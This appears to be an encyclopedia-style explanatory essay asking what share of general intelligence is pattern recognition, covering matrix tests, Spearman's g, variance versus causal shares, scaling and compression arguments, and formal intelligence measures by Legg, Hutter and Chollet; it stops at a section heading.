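# How much of general intelligence is pattern recognition?

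## What the question asks

General intelligence is the capacity of a person, animal or machine to learn and solve problems across very different domains. Pattern recognition, in the loose everyday sense, is the ability to pick out regularities, such as recognizing a face, continuing a sequence or guessing the end of a sentence. Psychologists have used pattern puzzles to estimate people's intelligence since the 1930s, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now set similar puzzles for machines. They disagree about how much a high score shows about the test-taker's other abilities.

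One answer is that intelligence is mostly pattern recognition. Diau gives the boldest version in *Rethinking Intelligence*, arguing that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use large-scale pattern matching to do what people once thought needed symbolic reasoning or abstract planning, and that human intelligence works the same way. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) draw a narrower conclusion from experiments, that both people and language models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning about causes.

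The opposite answer treats pattern recognition as a small, easily tested part of something larger. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, contrast pattern recognition, which is about prediction, with building models of the world, which people use to explain what they see, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. They think pattern recognition can speed up model-building but isn't the core of intelligence. The parts they found lacking in the neural networks of the time include an infant's grasp of how objects behave and what other people want. Others who hold this view think nobody has yet identified most of the remaining parts. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) takes a middle position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), treating large stores of patterns as the foundation of thought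 but holding that something else has to organise and regulate them.

These answers lead to different expectations of a mind or machine that gets nearly every item right on a hard pattern test. If pattern recognition is most of intelligence, the high scorer should do well at most other things too and have few weaknesses. If it is a small part, the high scorer may fail at ordinary tasks, and the score is little help in predicting which ones. The difference rarely matters in practice for people, because a person who is good at puzzles also has the other usual human abilities, which a machine may lack.

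### Three abilities with one name

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "pattern recognition", which covers at least three abilities.

Perceptual recognition means assigning an input, such as a face, a sound or a scan, to a known category. The standard example is recognising a cat. *Short version (courtesy of Nanashi)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most people can do this across contexts with little effort, while writing an explicit procedure for it takes great scientific ability. The post also gives reasoning only a "relatively small" role in high-level thinking. The cat example doesn't establish this, because it shows that one skill works well without explicit reasoning but not how many other skills are like it.

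Statistical prediction means guessing missing or next data from regularities learned over many examples. Developers first train language models this way, by having them predict text in vast amounts of writing. A person does something similar when they read that the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, then predict whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Studdiford and Lupyan tested 142 people and 46 language models on such scenarios. Nearly everyone answers correctly when the soup is on the stove. But when the soup is on the table and the rest of the wording is the same, both people and models often miss that it will get colder. On average, people chose the better of two completions 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

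We would expect errors like these if people respond to familiar combinations of words and scenes, and they fit poorly with the idea that people consult a tidy inner model of stoves and heat. But as Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge, someone could understand heat well and show it in only some of their answers. To find out what produced the errors, they altered the activity of units inside the language models, which nobody can do to the human participants. So the evidence about people rests on how much their answers resemble the models' answers, and that resemblance is uneven. The model that best matched the human answers was right only 61 percent of the time, while two stronger models reached 87 and 90 percent and resembled people less.

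Rule induction means working out an unstated rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. Matrix tests, the best known of which is Raven's Progressive Matrices, consist of rule induction problems. The test taker sees a grid of figures with one missing and picks the figure that completes it. Here is an item described in words, using a ring, a cross and a dot.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
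|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | ring, cross | cross, dot | ring, dot |
| Middle row | dot | ring, dot | ring |
| Bottom row | ring, cross, dot | ring, cross | ? |

In the top two rows, the right-hand figure keeps any mark that appears in just one of the other two. The ring and the dot each appear once in the top row, so both are kept. In the middle row the ring appears once and the dot twice, so only the ring is kept. In the bottom row the ring and the cross each appear twice and the dot once, so the missing figure is a dot by itself. The top row rules out two other rules that a solver might guess first, that the right-hand figure combines everything in the other two or that it keeps only what they share, because the cross appears in the left and middle figures but not on the right.

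A solver can also notice that every mark in the grid appears in a row either twice or not at all, and that the dot has so far appeared only once in the bottom row. This gives the right answer without any thought of combining figures. Readers of Sinick's essay *Innate mathematical ability* (2015) similarly solved its sample matrix item in different ways. One described an exactly-one rule, and another saw that the positions of each mark formed a rectangle, which led to the same answer and so the same score.

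Sinick uses "abstract pattern recognition ability" to mean the ability to answer items of this type. *IQ of Neural Networks* (2017) also classes such puzzles as pattern recognition, and describes a program that learned to solve them from computer-generated examples. The program was a convolutional network, a design that engineers use mainly for labelling images, so a tool for perceptual recognition solved a rule-induction task. The name of a task therefore doesn't determine which method a solver uses. Lake and colleagues use "pattern recognition" to mean learning features that predict a label, a value or an action. Inferring a rule from three rows of figures is closer to what they call model-building. A writer who calls pattern recognition central to intelligence, thinking of matrix puzzles, therefore doesn't contradict one who calls it peripheral, thinking of labelled photographs.

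### General intelligence and g

"Intelligence" also has two meanings. It can mean the capacity to learn and solve problems in many domains, or *g*, a statistic that psychologists compute from test scores.

When a class sits an exam, the variance measures how much the pupils' marks differ. It is the average of the squared differences between each pupil's mark and the class average. The correlation between two exams measures how closely the two sets of marks rise and fall together. It is 1 when the marks rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when marks on one exam fall in a perfect straight line as marks on the other rise. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in one exam's marks that a straight-line prediction from the other exam's marks accounts for.

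People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman published the classic case in 1904. Among the pupils he studied, performance in French and in English correlated at .67, so English accounted for 45 percent of the variance in French (.67 squared). *General intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style entry on LessWrong, gives the figure as 67 percent, without squaring the correlation. All of Spearman's correlations were positive, even the one between French and telling musical pitches apart. Researchers have since repeated the finding many times across cultures and populations, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*.

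Spearman summarised these correlations with a factor, a computed quantity that stands for what several tests have in common. The factor common to all the tests is *g*. A test's correlation with a factor is called its loading, and the square of the loading is the fraction of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. In Spearman's data, French had a loading of .88 on *g*, so *g* accounted for about 77 percent of its variance. Music had a loading of .65, so *g* accounted for about 42 percent.

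Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, later separated fluid reasoning, which is used to solve new problems that stored knowledge does not answer, from stored knowledge itself, such as vocabulary and learned procedures. Cattell's student John Horn illustrated the difference with a riddle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe. The others have two legs, and half of them go barefoot. How many shoes are there? Someone who remembers school algebra can call the number of one-legged patients *x*, add two shoes for each of half the remaining 100 − *x*, and find that the *x* cancels. A child who has never learned algebra can reason that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, as the one-legged patients do. Both get 100. Matrix tests aim to measure the child's kind of reasoning, since their figures require no vocabulary or school subjects.

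Every quantity in this vocabulary describes differences between people. *General intelligence* uses an analogy from flight to show why this matters. Someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up at all. It would not help much to measure many pigeons and extract a "Fly-Q" that predicts which of them fly faster or turn more tightly, because all the pigeons can fly. On this view, general intelligence is whatever lets humans learn so many more things than chimpanzees can, and a statistic computed within one species bears on it only indirectly. The entry does treat *g* as some evidence, because a species without general intelligence would probably not show a general factor either.

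*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* examines how far *g* describes the workings of a single mind. In the study, 101 young adults did nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months, so the researchers could see which of a person's abilities rise and fall together from day to day and compare this with the usual pattern across people. *g* was much less prominent within persons than between them, and the structure differed from one person to another. Nine tasks and 101 young adults are a narrow base for a general theory of the mind, but they are enough to show that the two structures can differ. *g* might still reflect some real mechanism, but the existence of a factor does not establish one. A passage quoted in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* makes the same point about interpreting factors as mental processes, saying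 that the interpretation "does not logically follow".

### Three kinds of share

Someone who asks what fraction of intelligence a pattern test captures could be asking for any of three quantities.

A test's variance share is how much of the difference in ability between test-takers it accounts for. *IQ of Neural Networks* appeals to a variance share when it justifies its choice of puzzles by their high correlation with general intelligence. Sinick also appeals to one in estimating that "something like 30%" of what separates the best mathematicians from other mathematicians is the ability to see the patterns in very hard matrix items. That would be 30 percent of a difference within a highly selected group, not 30 percent of what doing mathematics consists of.

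A test's coverage share is the fraction of the abilities or tasks making up intelligence that it samples, so it depends on how those are listed. In the psychologist John Carroll's scheme, *g* stands above a handful of intermediate abilities, each of which stands above many specific ones. Macmillan's *What Is Intelligence?*, a textbook chapter, notes that intelligence in this scheme may therefore be one thing, a few abilities or many narrow processes, depending on the level considered. Suppose that a matrix test samples only fluid reasoning. Cattell and Horn eventually distinguished about seven broad abilities, including quantitative reasoning, auditory thinking and fluency of recall, so on their list the test covers about one ability in seven. The American psychologist J. P. Guilford proposed 150 abilities, and a test that samples one of those covers less than 1 percent. Both figures give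 every ability the same weight, so they don't show which abilities matter most.

A component's contribution share is how much performance would fall if it were removed, or rise if it alone improved. These amounts can differ. For example, someone who cannot see scores nothing on a printed matrix test, but sharper than normal eyesight doesn't raise the score.

The variance share and the contribution share can differ greatly, as a toy case shows. Suppose performance equals A times B, where A is skill at rule induction and B is something a person needs in order to use that skill, such as the ability to keep a goal in mind. Four people have A scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and all have a B score of 10, so they perform at 20, 40, 60 and 80. A accounts for 100 percent of the variance in performance and B for none, so a variance study of these four people would not detect B. But reducing either A or B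 to zero would reduce everyone's performance to zero. Each component therefore has a contribution share of 100 percent, and the two contribution shares add up to 200 percent.

Now suppose four more people join the group, with the same A scores but a B of 1. They perform at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Across all eight people, A accounts for about 20 percent of the variance and B for about 67 percent. The remaining 13 percent comes from the interaction between them, because a point of A adds ten times as much to performance when B is ten times as high. Adding the newcomers has reduced A's share of the variance from 100 percent to about 20, although performance is still A times B.

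This arithmetic also appears in the dispute over heredity and environment. In a 1958 textbook, the psychologist Donald Hebb compared asking how much heredity contributes to intelligence with asking how much the width of a field contributes to its area. Tredoux (2019), who quotes Hebb at length in *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles*, replies that differences in height explain all the differences in area among rectangles of the same width, and that two things can be equally essential without being equally important. Both of Tredoux's points are correct, and the four people with equal B are an example of the first. Macmillan's textbook figure *A geometric analogy to heritability* also makes the first point about groups of rectangles, but says it is senseless to ask how much width contributes to the area of a single rectangle.

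Tredoux also tries to rank the sides of a single rectangle. In one that measures 3 by 4, the longer side contributes more. That works because both sides are measured in the same unit. Skill at rule induction and the ability to keep a goal in mind have no common unit, so nobody can compare their sizes directly. His other example is a better model of what a ranking needs. Hercules stands on a scale with a bee on his nose, and their weights add. In a sum, one can remove each part, note the loss, and get shares that total 100 percent.

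Some components of intelligence probably add and others multiply, and which do which is an empirical question. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* supports multiplication, at least for language models, arguing that sampling from a store of patterns without coordination yields repetitive, generic or incoherent text. If that is right, asking whether the store or the coordination makes up more of intelligence is like asking whether width or height makes up more of a rectangle's area.

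In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is absurd. Geneticists instead divide up the variation between individuals, but Lewontin objects that this answers a different question. A cause can account for little variance either because it has little effect or because everyone in the population has the same amount of it, and the calculation does not show which is the case. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) similarly argues that analysis of variance is poorly suited to measuring causal strength. Variance shares remain useful for describing who will do better than whom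 in a population like the one studied.

The fraction of intelligence that is pattern recognition depends on what kind of share one means. A share of variance leaves out any component that all test-takers have equally, however much depends on it. For healthy adults, such components might include understanding the instructions, remembering what they did a minute ago, and wanting to finish. Some of these vary a little from person to person, and to that extent they do enter the statistics.

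### The missing denominator

Even after we specify the kind of share, we need to specify what it is a share of. Variance shares look precise because they are shares of the total variance in a particular set of scores from a particular group. That total leaves out abilities that no test in the set measures. Spearman's finding that *g* accounted for 78 percent of the variance in French applies to his pupils and his choice of subjects. The figure would be the same whether those subjects covered nearly all of human ability or a small part of it.

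Coverage and contribution shares can only be calculated from a full list of the components of general intelligence, and there is no agreed list. *General intelligence* attributes human generality to some set of new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones, larger brains and other resources, and concedes that nobody knows how many such things there are. A test that samples three components covers half of a list of six but 5 percent of a list of sixty. Psychologists have the same difficulty whenever they test for something that has no accepted standard measure. They have to use indirect evidence to show a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the thing it is named for.

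General intelligence may include a lot that the tests don't sample, or very little. Anyone who claims that large unmeasured components remain needs positive evidence of them. If all healthy adults share a component, that evidence has to come from cases where it varies. Brain injury can remove it, young children may not yet have it, and another species or a machine may never have had it. Development seems to be such a case. The paper *Binet's Error* argues that the mechanisms behind children's growing ability differ from those behind the differences between individuals.

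## Theoretical arguments on both sides

Without an agreed list of the components of intelligence, several writers have argued from first principles about how much of it is pattern recognition. Those who think the share is large mostly start from statistical prediction, while those who think it is small mostly start from kinds of understanding that they believe pattern matching can't supply. Others have tried to define the whole of intelligence with a formula, which would provide a total to measure that share against.

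### Prediction and compression

The argument from prediction starts with a result about codes. To store a text in as few bits (binary digits) as possible, a programmer gives short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones. If a predictor gives probability *p* to the symbol that actually comes next, the best code uses −log₂ *p* bits for it. A letter with a predicted probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, so better prediction makes a smaller file. Conversely, a code that uses 1 bit for a symbol is equivalent to a prediction that the symbol had a probability of 1/2.

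Suppose a compressor is given a huge body of text that includes many correct sums of two four-digit numbers. A table of all such sums, allowing leading zeros, has 100 million entries. The method taught in school needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Given enough sums, the smallest compressed file contains the method. Advocates extend this argument to everything people write about. If stories follow from facts about objects, causes and motives, then the best compressor contains those facts, and so does the best predictor.

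The writer Gwern works through this for language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. Gwern uses a model's average error, in bits per character, to describe the order in which it learns things.

| Error (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so it guesses at random |
| about 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
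| 3 to 4 | Whole words, punctuation and plurals |
| just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| about 2 | Sentences that begin to make sense, though some put Washington's presidency after Jefferson's |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | As much as a person who does the same guessing task |

Later gains in prediction are tiny. One of Gwern's examples is a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" has a loss of one bit on that word. The sentence has about 73 characters, so always getting the pronoun right lowers the average loss by only about 0.014 bits per character.

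By these figures, about 7.3 bits separate a random guesser from a person, and a model at 2 bits has covered 6 of them, or 82 percent, mostly through spelling, vocabulary and word association. Gwern thinks the last bits require most of what people mean by intelligence, because they depend on logic, common sense and the ability to follow other people's schemes. A count of bits therefore measures how much of a text is easy to predict, but not how much ability it takes to predict the rest.

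The argument describes a predictor whose error has already fallen to the human level. It doesn't show that any feasible amount of training would produce one, so Gwern did not find it convincing. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, also solves AI on paper, but no computer can run it. Reaching human-level error might likewise have required more text than exists, far larger networks or a different design. A model might also have kept lowering its error by absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. The average error doesn't show the difference, because a one-bit improvement in predicting a rare surname counts the same as one in predicting an inference about causes. Commenters on the LessWrong post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* had the same disagreement. One pointed out that every prediction problem reduces in principle to predicting a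 string of 0s and 1s, and another replied that people don't learn social life that way.

Even if training a system to predict does produce human-level intelligence, the number of components in that intelligence remains open. The system might contain a method for arithmetic, a grasp of causes and an understanding of other people. "Prediction" would then describe the task it was trained on, and someone who thinks pattern recognition is a small share of intelligence could list the same parts.

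### Scaling

In Gwern's strong version, the scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can feasibly train ever larger networks on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. The main evidence in 2020 was GPT-3, which was 117 times as large as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but it could translate, do arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

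Gwern argues that a large network works like a collection of many smaller models. Those that memorise cases fit the data fastest. But when the data are varied enough, these models become too big or predict badly, and the ones that encode a general rule come to dominate. Gwern cites a similar effect in video games. Programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had not seen.

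This answers the worry about feasibility better than the compression argument does, because it rests on what training produced, but it is less definite. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's new abilities would appear where they did, or who could say what a larger model would learn.

Gwern contrasts the strong version with a weak one, which the essay attributes to the AI company DeepMind. On the weak version, researchers must find the right algorithm for each ability, such as exploration or long-term memory, and can then scale up each one. The two versions differ over how many parts someone has to design. Either could lead to a mind with the same number of parts, so evidence for the strong version is not evidence that intelligence has only one component. Gwern doesn't claim that prediction is everything, and describes GPT as "not the whole picture, but a big part"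 of artificial general intelligence. The essay also borrows an image that ranks three kinds of learning by size without measuring them: learning from raw data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the frosting, and learning from rewards is the cherry.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejects the strong version in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a trained network as a curve fitted to past data and then frozen, which can retrieve and blend what it has stored but can't combine it into new procedures. He credits the advances of late 2024 to systems that search for solutions or adjust themselves while working on a problem, an ability he says scaling had not supplied. An advocate of scaling could reply that the search depends on a trained network to suggest promising steps. The two sides would then agree on what the system contains, but still disagree about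 which part was responsible for the advances.

### Retrieval and analogy

Another argument that pattern recognition makes up a large share of general intelligence is that much human thought consists of retrieval and analogy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton have all defended versions of this idea, and Diau gives a recent one.

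Diau argues that a single mechanism, matching new cases to stored patterns, produces both the errors and the successes of human thinking. In base-rate neglect, for example, someone judges that a quiet, tidy stranger is a librarian because the stranger resembles a stored type, and ignores how few librarians there are. Diau finds a bias of this sort for each ability that people usually attribute to reasoning, including planning, abstraction and judging causes. As evidence from expertise, Diau cites studies which found that chess grandmasters retrieve familiar arrangements of pieces instead of calculating every line. Diau also explains insight as a sudden match between a new problem and an old one.

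The errors are good evidence that resemblance drives some judgments. They are weaker evidence about the judgments people get right, since someone who remembers how few librarians there are may be doing something other than matching. Diau's account is also hard to test, because it counts both failures and successes as matching. Appealing to retrieval also leaves open how people acquire the patterns they retrieve. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) remark that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They treat this as obvious and did not test it. If they are right, Kasparov's skill can't consist only of remembered positions, since many of those would mean something different under the new rules.

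Diau and Gwern reach similar conclusions from conflicting premises. Diau says that language models succeed without models of the world, and takes this as a sign that people may not need them either. Gwern says that a language model has to understand the world to predict text really well. Current language models can therefore support Diau's argument only if they lack world models, and Gwern's only if they have them.

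### Patterns and models

Lake and colleagues argue that pattern recognition is a small share of general intelligence by distinguishing it from building causal models. Chollet's textbook illustrates what a causal model adds with the example of landing a rocket on the moon. An engineer who trained a network to do this by trial and error would need tens of thousands of launches, perhaps millions. People worked out the physics and could do it in one or a few attempts. They can also use the physics to plan for conditions that no launch has tested, such as a moon half as heavy.

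Chollet distinguishes two ways of comparing things. The first is by similarity, as when someone who has seen many beetles matches a new one to the nearest of a few typical examples they have formed in their mind. The second is by exact structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same steps in the same order and replaces both with one. He associates similarity with perception and intuition, and exact structure with reasoning and planning. He thinks trained networks are good at the first and have almost no ability to produce the second, so they lack half of what intelligence requires, "arguably the most important half". The "half" comes from counting one of two abilities, so a longer list would change the fraction.

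The contrast is less useful for estimating a share if a predictor can learn causal models internally. Suppose a network trained by statistical prediction learns an exact procedure for addition because the procedure takes less space than a table of sums. Matching by similarity would still differ from following a procedure, but the predictor would contain both. Chollet partly concedes this. He writes that one can, to an extent, embed step-by-step programs in a smooth curve, as one can fit a formula to any set of points given enough coefficients, but he argues that doing so is very inefficient. His evidence includes language models that added numbers correctly only about 70 percent of the time, but those were older systems, and their results can't show what every network of that type must do.

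Experiments can test whether networks learn such models. Studdiford and Lupyan's soup scenarios are one such test, because a network that had learned how stoves work should notice when the soup is on the table. Many networks missed this, but two stronger ones were usually right. That fits Gwern's account, in which networks learn familiar word associations early in training and finer points about causes late. But it doesn't establish that the stronger networks represent heat. They might instead have a larger and more detailed stock of associations, which could produce the same scores.

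A network may also learn something other than memorised cases or the model a person would use. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, discuss programs that label images. Researchers can make these programs mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs respond consistently to features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics who took the errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing about the objects. So a network that labels ordinary pictures well may still lack the human concept, and its bizarre mistakes don't show that it has only memorised cases.

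### What the picture does not show

In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) claim that most of intelligence lies out of sight. They compare it to the universe, which in the standard account consists mostly of dark energy and dark matter that astronomers can't observe directly. The five things they call the dark matter of vision are what objects are for, how objects behave physically, what people intend, what causes what, and what people prefer. In one scene they describe, a viewer can tell that water is about to come out of a kettle, that someone has stood a ketchup bottle on its cap so that gravity will help the ketchup come out, and that there must be a glass table under the dog, because otherwise the dog would be floating.

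The 72 percent figure describes the universe and does not come from measuring vision or intelligence. Zhu and colleagues say they borrow the concept to raise awareness of missing dimensions. Astronomers can estimate how much they don't see because they have a model that links it to the matter they do see. A similar estimate for intelligence would need a measure of total performance and a theory of how much of it recognition explains. Zhu and colleagues also treat darkness as a matter of degree. A face is easy to recognise from its appearance, a chair is harder because chairs vary so much, and inferring the liquid inside a kettle requires common sense. A proportion would depend on where along this range someone drew the line.

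Zhu and colleagues do give evidence that some of the hidden factors involve separate mechanisms. In a brain-imaging study, Fang and He showed volunteers pictures of tools and faces. When they suppressed the pictures with moving, high-contrast textures, one visual pathway still responded to tools but not to faces. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the brain perceives what an object can do through a mechanism independent of the one for recognising faces. This supports the view that vision has several components but gives little indication of how large each one is.

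The metaphor of darkness also blurs the difference between information missing from one picture and information missing from the data as a whole. No pixel records why the ketchup bottle is upside down. But a program that learns from millions of pictures and the text that accompanies them has many clues about ketchup, gravity and impatience, so it may learn what a single photograph doesn't show.

### Intelligence without a scale

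The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the question that both sides are trying to answer. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are very many combinations of goal and environment, and a system can be excellent at one and hopeless at another. Reducing this to one number would require dividing the possible tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts. They think that no way of doing so is uniquely right, and that for any formula there will be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. If they are right, there is no single total that pattern recognition could be a fraction of.

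They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar from people. A sceptic therefore can't infer low general intelligence from one absurd mistake, just as human susceptibility to optical illusions doesn't show that people are unintelligent. Nor can an enthusiast infer broad ability from a high IQ score. Puzzle scores may go along with other abilities in people, but that doesn't show that they do in AI.

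Part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is weaker. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly, to some extent even within a species. That is hard to reconcile with the positive correlations among human mental tests that researchers have found repeatedly since Spearman. The lack of a unique weighting also doesn't make every comparison arbitrary, because a system that does better than another on every task comes out ahead under any set of positive weights. The weights matter when each system does better on some tasks, which is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect with people and AI.

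### Weighting every possible environment

Legg and Hutter tried to find a weighting that does not depend on human taste. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each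 extra bit. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E.

Deep Blue gets a low total because it earns a high reward in chess and little in other environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards gets a higher total, because so many environments have some regularity that it can exploit.

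Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They point out that intelligence tests reward the same preference. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Matrix tests also reward the simplest pattern, so under this definition they sample something that helps in a great many environments.

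Another of their examples shows that it doesn't sample everything the formula rewards. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, for a small reward, or climb, for none. After climbing, it always slides down, for 16 times the reward that resting would give in the same round. An agent that has learned the exact reward for each action, but considers only the next one, stays at the bottom. It has found the pattern but does badly because it doesn't look two steps ahead.

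The share that a test captures depends on how the environments are weighted. For example, suppose there are only three environments and two reference computers, A and B, and the shortest descriptions of the environments have different lengths on A than on B.

| Environment | Length and weight on A | Length and weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | 2 bits, 1/4 | 4 bits, 1/16 |
| Finding food | 3 bits, 1/8 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
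| Bargaining | 4 bits, 1/16 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| Puzzles' share of total weight | 57 percent | 14 percent |

Suppose one agent earns 0.9 on puzzles and 0.2 on each of the others, while a second earns 0.3 on puzzles and 0.6 on each of the others. Scores are divided by the total weight, so a perfect agent gets 1. On computer A, the first agent scores 0.60 and the second 0.43. On computer B, the first scores 0.30 and the second 0.56. The ranking reverses, though neither agent has changed, because a puzzle test covers most of intelligence on computer A but only a seventh of it on computer B.

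Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change with the reference computer. Either of two computers can run a program that imitates the other, and a theorem shows that the lengths differ between them by at most the length of that program. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a 10-bit difference changes it by a factor of about 1,000. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference computer is simple.

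Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the weighting of environments can make an agent's intelligence score depend almost entirely on its first action. They describe an environment in which that action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to none forever. They give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight and divide the remaining 0.1 percent among all the environments in the usual way. The weighting is still valid, because no environment has a weight of zero. Any agent that makes the right first move now scores above 0.999, and any agent that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001. They also prove that, with a suitably chosen computer, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum, while AIXI, built to be the best possible agent, can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter call these computers unnatural, but they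 know of no successful definition of a natural one, and conclude that the measure is subjective.

The weights also produce odd results when nobody contrives them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at 100 bits or below. Complicated machines therefore hardly affect the score, which *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* overlooks when it suggests that people would score very low because they couldn't predict a random complicated machine. Legg and Hutter leave the human score open, since people should do well in very simple environments but nobody knows how well they would do in others.

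No program can compute K exactly, which makes it hard to turn the formula into a working test, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the formula's weights. Someone who cares about medical decisions, for instance, has no obvious reason to give an environment less weight because it takes longer to describe.

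### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's own definition, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), starts from the observation that skill and intelligence can come apart. A developer can give a program any amount of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His formula, slightly simplified in notation, is:

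Intelligence = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

The average runs over a chosen set of tasks, which he calls the scope. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is the value that the person making the comparison places on solving it. C is a curriculum, a sequence of practice that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula. P stands for priors, the relevant information the system starts with, and E for experience, the relevant new information it receives in practice.

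Generalisation difficulty (GD) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far practice falls short of what the task later demands. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line, in an example where the simplest rule for past data prepares a system poorly for new data. The system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this gives the wrong answer for the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A system that kept both examples and compared the new point with the nearest one would have been right.

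Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest hypothesis about how the world works. Chollet's warning about simplicity concerns behaviour, so it conflicts with their view less than it seems to. He argues that an agent that keeps only the simplest behaviour that would have succeeded so far discards information that might later matter.

Under Chollet's formula, two systems with the same test score can differ in intelligence. Suppose both solve the same task to the same standard, with a value and skill level of 1, a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and only one possible curriculum. Both start with priors of 0.2, but one needs 0.1 units of experience and the other needs 1.0. The faster learner's result is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2, and the slower learner's is 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5, so the faster learner is four times as intelligent on this definition. Interpreting a puzzle score therefore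 requires knowing what the test-taker already knew and how much it had practised. Chollet tried to control for both in the ARC-AGI puzzles, which he based on this definition.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet wants a practical definition and doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. He lists other kinds of efficiency that his definition leaves out, including how efficiently a system uses time, energy and computing power, and how well it avoids danger while learning.

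Chollet does not try to weight tasks neutrally, because he considers the value of one set of tasks over another "entirely subjective". He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all minds. He notes that people are themselves specialists, good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and effectively unable to do it in four. He recommends judging machines on tasks that matter to humans, with human abilities as the reference. His formula does not show what share of those tasks a pattern test represents. He says the makers of a test should find out by measuring how well success on it predicts success on a range of real-world tasks.

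## What matrix tests measure in people

Psychologists have long checked how well people's success on one test correlates with their success on other tasks, as Chollet recommends doing for machines. From this work, Sinick concluded in a 2015 LessWrong essay that tests of the Raven's type are perhaps the purest tests of IQ, because scores on them correlate with *g* at about .8, as high as any part of an IQ battery, and the items require no knowledge of any subject. If he is right, a matrix test captures most of what makes one person better than another at mental tests in general. Anyone can do the simplest form of the calculation behind the .8 by hand.

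### How *g* is extracted

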